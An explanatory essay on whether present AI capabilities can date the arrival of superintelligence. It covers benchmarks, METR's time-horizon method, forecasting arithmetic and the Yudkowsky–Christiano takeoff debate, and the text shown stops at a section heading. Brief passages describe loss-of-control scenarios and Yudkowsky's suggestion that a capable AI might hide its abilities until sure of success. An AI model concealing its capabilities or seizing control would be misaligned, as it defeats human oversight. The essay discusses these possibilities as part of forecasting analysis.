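# Do current AI capabilities tell us when superintelligence will arrive, and how can general readers track progress?

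## What is being measured and what is being forecast

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in all intellectual activities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that he expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to build. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea under its present name. By 2026 many of the largest AI companies were aiming to build human-level AI within a decade, and forecasters were estimating when superintelligence might follow.

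People who argue about when superintelligence will arrive usually point to what AI systems can do today. One person may conclude that it is near because a model has proved a hard theorem, while another concludes that it is far off because the same model misread a simple request. Both are inferring a claim about the future from an observation about the present, and the inference depends on unstated premises.

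### The basic terms

To count as superintelligence, an AI must surpass people at nearly every kind of cognitive work. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not count because each surpasses people at only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower milestone, is AI roughly as able as a skilled human across most cognitive work.

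Definitions of both vary a good deal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence has to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine that beat every living expert one at a time, and lost to a whole research field, would pass the common definition and fail theirs. At the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions of AGI, from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. (They disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked.)

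A capability is what a system can do when directed to, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A system can have a capability without tending to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that could explain how to develop a bioweapon but refrains. Tests of propensity therefore measure habits. The research for *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) began with traits such as risk aversion, introversion and a willingness to talk about subjects one doesn't know.

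A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks combine others. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many developers, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The firm changes the index's contents as models improve. With version 5, on 27 October 2026, it added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three.

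### Frontier models in November 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, released or not. The frontier models of late 2026 descended from the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Companies increasingly ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, writing and running programs and looking things up.

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The leader at the end of October had scored 58. Fable 5.2's lead depended partly on how much money was spent running it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the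 newsletter thezvi, points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting, and that the top models tied at 62 at the next setting down.

These systems were already doing much of the work inside the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and a figure from OpenAI's research organisation of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In mathematics, Genewein and colleagues list a proof by an OpenAI model about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch. Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but a claim that large needs stronger evidence than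 a newsletter report.

The same systems had plain weaknesses, so there is evidence for calling them either brilliant or unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best score in mid-November was 54 on a factual recall test that runs from −100 to +100 and penalises invented answers. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first overall on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks, yet judged it bad at software engineering.

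### Time until what?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A careful timeline gives probabilities for different years, such as a 10% chance by an earlier year and a 50% chance by a later one, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

A forecast also has to name its milestone. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because they are predicting different events. The computer scientist is predicting the first AGI system, which might exist only inside the company that built it, while the economist is predicting when such systems will be used in enough workplaces to show up in statistics. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, although software spreads faster than electric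 motors.

The same group of respondents can give dates decades apart for different milestones without changing their view of the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

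Forecasters closest to the subject now divide progress into more specific milestones. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members expect fast progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. It defined this as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A headline that reported both forecasts as "superintelligence in 2027" would hide the difference between them.

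Loss of control is another separate milestone, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to ASIS International's summary of the Safety Report, experts differ widely on how likely this is, and some call it implausible.

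Humans might not lose control of AI at the same time as superintelligence arrives. It could happen earlier, since a system with superhuman skill in only a few fields, such as hacking or AI research, might be enough if it also had the propensity to take control and the access it needed. It could happen later, or never, if people could still correct systems far more able than themselves. In a November 2026 post on thezvi, Mowshowitz also separates the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from the moment when anyone can see that AI is in charge. He quotes Eli Lifland's worry that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, along with an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Capability scores do little to settle when humans might lose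 control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that many evaluations report performance without connecting it to loss of control.

### From a measurement to a date

To predict from today's AI systems when superintelligence will arrive, forecasters measure what current systems can do and fit a trend through past measurements. They then choose a threshold on the same scale to represent superintelligence, or AI able to build it, and estimate when the trend will cross that threshold.

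In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take a person around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. The study projects that, if the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality. Readers can see and dispute each step from measurement to forecast. But the same scale can't provide a date for superintelligence, because a model could reach the top by doing all these tasks passably and still be far below the best humans.

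A test score is a valid measure only if it reflects an ability that carries over to work outside the test. Scores can overstate or understate that ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), and a test records only performance. A capable model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. For this reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Comparisons of scores may also omit the strongest models, since developers keep some of them internal for months.

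The choice of tasks causes the opposite error. Most benchmarks use self-contained problems that are easy to check, as Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but at work people often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well. Naam makes this case most forcefully in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he disputes what people infer from the scores rather than the scores themselves. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker performance than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

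The trend needs scores that are comparable from year to year, and these are hard to get. Once models ace one benchmark, researchers write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that each test has its own scale, so the results can't be joined into one long trend line. The evaluation organisation METR addresses this with its "time horizon", which grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This puts easy and hard tests on one scale, but estimates at the top of it are rough. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so he could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

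Even if past progress followed a clean line, we would need a reason to expect it to continue. Genewein and colleagues look at what drives it. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit of computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Effective compute is an input, and they leave open whether multiplying it by ten would raise ability by a fixed amount or in proportion. Bottlenecks could slow progress, while recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could accelerate it.

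The threshold is the least supported part of the reasoning. Forecasters have to choose which score would amount to superintelligence, or to a system that could build one, before any such system exists to check their choice against. The AI Futures Project once used METR's time horizon to forecast the arrival of a far narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, and even whether any finite value does.

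The date then follows by arithmetic. If a quantity now stands at *H*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *T*, the wait is *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. If it doubles every six months, a threshold 100 times the present value is about 40 months away, and a threshold 1,000 times the present value is about 60 months away. Because a tenfold difference in thresholds moves the date by only 20 months, forecasters with very different assumptions can seem to agree when growth is steadily exponential. But if the doubling time stretches to a year, both waits double, and if no value on the scale corresponds to the milestone, the formula can't give a date. The calculation also holds only if nobody intervenes. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

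### Level, rate and distance

Arguments about when superintelligence will arrive tend to mix up three questions: how capable AI systems are now, how fast they are improving, and how far they still have to go. Answering one doesn't answer the others.

Two travellers are driving along the same road at 60 kilometres an hour. One knows from her map that her destination is 180 kilometres away, so she expects to arrive in three hours. The other has only a speedometer and an odometer. He knows precisely how fast he is going and how far he has come, but without a map he can't say when he will arrive. If both now double their speed, she can revise her estimate to an hour and a half. He learns something useful, that he will arrive sooner than he otherwise would have, but he still can't estimate when.

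Most of the news of November 2026 was about how fast AI is improving. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single reason for moving their forecast to 2027. To turn the rate into a year, they had to add their own estimate of how much research skill AI still lacks. Someone who accepts METR's figure can estimate that gap differently and arrive at a different date. Naam's objection is about the progress already made, which he thinks is smaller on real work than the charts imply.

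## The argument that present abilities cannot tell us the date

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no achievement in AI would ever give people a clear sign that human-level AI was close. MIRI has since applied much the same reasoning to superintelligence.

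The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky interprets this as showing that people look to one another before they react because they are afraid of seeming foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He argued that AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but never a shared signal that would let people act together in this way.

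Yudkowsky also predicted that, for fear of embarrassment, experts would hardly dare to call AGI even ten years away until very near the end. This prediction has held up less well than his view of the evidence. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote publicly that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant just before AGI arrived, so Wang's post doesn't strictly refute him. Wang was also reacting to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody had yet verified, so whether he was responding to a real sign of AGI is still arguable.

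### Experts misjudge how close they are

Yudkowsky's first premise is that even the people about to make a breakthrough often think it is decades away. In 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville flew, Wilbur Wright told Orville that powered flight was fifty years off. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the remark to a speech Wright gave on accepting a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, where he told the story as an example of his own misjudgment, so it is his recollection of a private conversation seven years earlier. The biographer Fred Kelly, whom O'Malley quotes in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not be relied upon*, has Wright saying "a thousand years" on the way home from that year's glider trials. Yet in a letter of May 1900, quoted in TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wright had written that he believed flight was possible. His 1901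 remark may have owed more to a bad season than to a considered forecast.

The example of the physicist Enrico Fermi is weaker. By Yudkowsky's account, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Someone who is 90% confident should expect to be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove bad judgment. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi later said net power from fission was fifty years away, but admits he kept no citation for it.

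Yudkowsky offers an explanation for why experts can think a breakthrough is decades away when it is near. "Fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do it", and an expert can think that whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. The timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts judge by their own knowledge and the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers who find the work exhausting today therefore can't infer much about how hard it will be with the tools available in five years.

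The obvious objection is that he picked his examples because they were surprising. Anyone who searches the history of technology for experts who were embarrassingly wrong will find some. On the discussion site MetaFilter, a reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI forecasts had erred in the opposite direction, since AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* now includes a counterexample alongside Wright: fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty.

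Yudkowsky had already conceded that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He claims only that the experts' impression of distance is much the same in both situations, so it can't tell us which one we are in. Two anecdotes are not enough to show that. Hearing experts say "decades away" should change the odds that a breakthrough is near according to

odds after = odds before × P(they say it | near) / P(they say it | far).

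Suppose, for illustration, that experts say "decades away" 95% of the time when a breakthrough really is decades away and 50% of the time when it is five years off. Hearing them say it should then cut the odds of a near date by almost half. Their opinion would be uninformative only if they said it equally often in both cases. The Wright and Fermi stories show that experts sometimes say it when a breakthrough is near. To find out how often, someone would have to collect the predictions of many experts in many fields, including the unremarkable cases in which they were right.

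Yudkowsky's evidence from AI itself is better. A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would outdo people at work. One group, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group, asked about every *task*, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for several individual jobs, and may have chosen a later final date to stay consistent with them. That would explain the gap, but it wouldn't make the answers more reliable, because a forecast that changes by 77 years with the order and wording of the questions can't be based on much knowledge of when machines will reach that level.

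He also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers present agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, and predicted that scores would not rise from 50% to 60% to 80% or 90%. Within months, a new method was scoring about 70%. That had not yet proved the prediction wrong, but it was hard to see why researchers who hesitated to predict the next two years were so confident about decades.

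### Nobody knows which abilities come last

Yudkowsky's second premise is that nobody has a list of the abilities AI still lacks and how hard each would be to add, and that nobody will have one until the work is nearly finished. With such a list, even experts who are poor at guessing dates could work one out. Without it, we can't be sure what a new achievement has taught us. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but mostly that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence. AlphaGo's victories at Go impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general. Even so, he wrote, we would have to watch a thousand Earths go through the same events to find out whether winning at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

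The first impressive feats that AI accomplishes will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each one looks like more progress than it is. A result can also impress people without showing a new ability. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The competition therefore happened to contain almost no problems that could have measured an advance.

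Current failures are just as hard to interpret. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the trouble AI systems had with the video game Pokémon in July 2025. In 2019, AI systems struggled to talk coherently, and fixing that did not take twenty years. For decades they could barely tell a cat from a car, until a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012. The supplement concludes that researchers will probably overcome the remaining obstacles. But a list of obstacles that were overcome has the same flaw as a list of surprised experts. It should also include MIRI's own example of self-driving cars, whose rare failures took far longer to fix than people expected.

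A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected number of rolls still to come is 20 at the start, after fifty rolls without a 1, and even just before the winning roll. More generally, if a missing discovery has the same probability *p* of arriving each year, the expected wait is always 1/*p* years, however many years have already passed. If the last step to superintelligence works like this, current systems, weak or strong, cannot show how close it is.

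### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, thinks that progress is unlikely to work like that. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which anyone could check. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, a change that would be easy to notice.

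If Christiano is right, AI will disrupt the economy before the most extreme kind of superintelligence arrives. Weak present abilities would then be evidence against a very near date, though we could not use them to tell whether that superintelligence is five years away or fifty.

Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano to explain. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that engineers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. The quality that people are trying to improve usually improves smoothly, even when other qualities jump.

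In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky grants that weaker AI will come first but denies that it must have much effect. He argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, for example, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower, and chimpanzees never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He adds that a capable AI might hide its abilities until it is sure of success, and that regulation and custom might keep useful AI out of the economy until much stronger AI arrives. In either case, there would be no economic warning.

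Both sides can find historical analogies, so the disagreement depends mainly on which part of AI development the analogies describe. Christiano's argument is strongest where many companies compete to improve the same product and sell each version. It is weaker for abilities that are useless until complete, or for systems that a company uses only internally.

Even smooth progress could leave little time. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it with the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still very steep. In the model that essay discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that Bostrom uses "slow takeoff" only for a change lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's "slow"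 takeoff, which lasts years, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. In lectures in November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also tried to replace competing anecdotes with a count. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for times when a technology jumped far ahead of its previous trend. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from the public and elsewhere, then completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials become superconducting.

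The researchers measured each leap by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They then judged by eye whether the old trend had been clear enough for the leap to count as "robust".

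| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends investigated | 38 |
| Trends with at least one leap of ten years or more | 20 |
| Leaps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Leaps of a hundred years or more | 39 |
| Leaps both large and robust | 14 |
| Events that caused those 14 leaps | 10 |
| Trends with at least one large and robust leap | 12 (32%) |

The 32% is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, because the researchers chose technologies they suspected had advanced in jumps. Even in this sample, only about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust leaps. Grace (2020), who co-wrote the study, counts another five events that caused robust leaps of ten to a hundred years. Breakthroughs like those in Yudkowsky's examples happen, but someone who expected one in any given year would usually be wrong.

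The results for AI favour Christiano. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping by ten years' worth of progress at once. Even AlexNet was not a jump of that size in image recognition, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

The study also supports his claim about what people aim at. Of 16 trends that recorded one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, 13 had a leap of at least ten years' progress, compared with only two of the six that came close to measuring what a product was for. Six trends is a very small sample, but the difference is in the direction he predicted.

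Yudkowsky's side can point to nuclear weapons, which gave about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. It is unclear whether they were any improvement per dollar, so the same invention can be a leap on one scale and not on another. The method also can't detect the arrival of a new ability, which matters for AI. The study's records of flight speed begin in 1903 and contain one leap, of 19 years of progress, in 1956. Because they only track how fast aircraft flew, they can't show the change from being unable to fly to being able to. If superintelligence depends on an ability that nobody can yet measure, trends in the measurable ones may be smooth until superintelligence arrives.

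### How wide is the human range?

MIRI's researchers think people misjudge AI's progress because they tend to grade it against humans. By that standard, a system that goes from the level of a poor student to that of a good one seems to have come a long way, with geniuses still far ahead. But on the full scale of possible intelligence, the gap between an average person and an outstanding one may be small, and AI could cross it quickly.

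The best example in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is Go. The paper says that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It also says that AI passed through the top human level similarly quickly in other board games and in predicting the structure of proteins. Someone who saw AI lose to weak Go professionals and concluded that it would need decades to beat the champion would have been badly wrong.

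Go may be an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games and learn the result of each. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on how people become experts and finds that practice works only where feedback is good. Chess masters and weather forecasters become highly skilled, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who seldom learn promptly and clearly whether they were right, gain much less from experience. AI that depends on similar feedback might surpass people quickly in mathematics but more slowly in diplomacy.

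The same paper nonetheless finds that it is possible to do better than the ordinary human level even in a field as unpredictable as world politics. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs, called superforecasters by the organisers, had an error score of 0.25 after a year, against 0.37 for the other participants (random guessing scores 0.5). They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that average people are not near the limit, but poor evidence that the human range is narrow, since the large gap was between humans.

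The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects a single scale of intelligence. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. His reply is enough to defend the idea that AI can become more intelligent than humans, but it doesn't show that the range of human intelligence is narrow, because ranking models doesn't measure the distances between them.

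The frontier models of November 2026 support Pinker's view to some extent, since they surpassed most mathematicians at certain problems but misread simple requests. A system that passes the human level in different skills years apart does not surpass people on any single date. Yet superintelligence requires nearly all of those skills, and by the time AI acquires the last one, it may have been far better than people at the others for years. The final gap could then close quickly and have large effects, even if no individual skill improved suddenly.

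### What scaling laws leave out

Some researchers hope to avoid these arguments by relying on a trend that is unusually regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's error falls predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. In simplified form, the relation with computing power *C* is

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^α,

where *L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, and *C*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to past results. If α is 0.05, for instance, ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 11%.

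Developers can therefore forecast a model's error before they build it, but the formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. A slightly lower error may mean that the model has learned a few more facts about football, or that it has begun to follow long arguments. MIRI's researchers object most strongly to the choice of a threshold, the amount of computing that is supposed to correspond to human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They say such guesses are close to pure speculation, and that drawing them on the same chart as a measured curve makes both look equally solid.

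We can still learn something about ability from scale. MIRI itself cites the "qualitative leaps in capability" of successive GPT models as a reason to expect superintelligence fairly soon. Larger models trained on more data became more useful, and people could see that without knowing how error translates into skill. But they had no direct measure of skill with a known relation to the work they cared about.

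### An unknown distance at a known speed

MIRI's researchers write that no observation or theory rules out either superintelligence within the next year or a stall in the progress of language models. It is therefore a mistake to expect decades of delay because a chatbot blundered, or superintelligence within months because an AI produced a brilliant proof.

Although they think the distance to superintelligence is unknowable, they would not be surprised if it arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They admit that they have no formal method for this forecast. They base it on rapid progress and on the tens of thousands of researchers, with tens of billions of dollars, who are searching for whatever is missing. Attempts are becoming more frequent, though nobody knows how likely each one is to succeed. Yudkowsky guesses that developers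 need zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

So even if present abilities cannot tell us the date, the speed of progress can still be evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how much progress is still needed and expects superintelligence in 2 to 40 years at last year's pace. If she learns that the pace has doubled, and expects it to stay there, her range becomes 1 to 20 years. The latest date is still twenty times as far off as the earliest, so her relative uncertainty is unchanged, but every date in the range has moved closer. This assumes that the faster pace applies to the abilities still missing. Someone who believes nobody is measuring those abilities can accept the doubling and keep the old forecast.

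## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR's researchers expect it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Task length has no upper limit, so anyone can extend the trend to a longer task and get a projected date for when AI will reach that horizon.

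METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work on its own for 16 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

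### From stopwatch to curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

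METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals to do them and timing their work. Most of the professionals had attended one of the world's top hundred universities, and they averaged about five years of experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. It had no timings for 21 tasks, so it estimated their length itself.

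They then ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so for each model they could fit a falling curve:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

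Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose the *h* and β that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which the same curve gives *p* = 80%, which happens when (*t*/*h*)^β equals one quarter.

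### Claude Mythos Preview at 50% and 80%

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% horizon is 0.194 times 16 hours, so the slope β is ln 0.25 / ln 0.194, or about 0.84. The odds of success therefore fall by about 44% each time the task doubles in length, which takes the model's chance of success from 50% at 16 hours to 36% at 32 hours. Because 16 hours is a minimum, the true slope may be gentler. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours with that set of tasks, since too few of them are hard enough for the best models to fail.

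In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life of *h*:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

This formula has no slope to adjust, so the 50% horizon, *h*, determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. For Mythos Preview, that is about 5 hours, well above the 3 hours 6 minutes METR found.

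| Length of task | Chance of success, METR's logistic curve | Chance of success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 96% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 24% | 6% |

Other models show the same pattern as Mythos Preview. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter for every model. This is probably because tasks that take people the same amount of time aren't equally hard for AI. METR broke down the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures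 had occurred randomly at a constant rate, it would have succeeded roughly half the time on each task. Mixing easy and impossible tasks makes the average success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so Ord's formula could still hold for a single task but not for the whole set.

The gap between the two horizons also matters to people who might rely on these systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar because generative AI's main weakness has always been unreliability. He points out that Mythos Preview had plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks at 80% success, and would have more at 95%.

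METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper, and that it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Extending the logistic curve anyway gives Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while Ord's formula gives 14 minutes. Marcus is right that a company that needs correct work 99 times out of 100 can't rely on such a model for 16-hour tasks. But his objection is about the length of the horizon and doesn't affect the measured rate of improvement.

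### From two seconds to a working week

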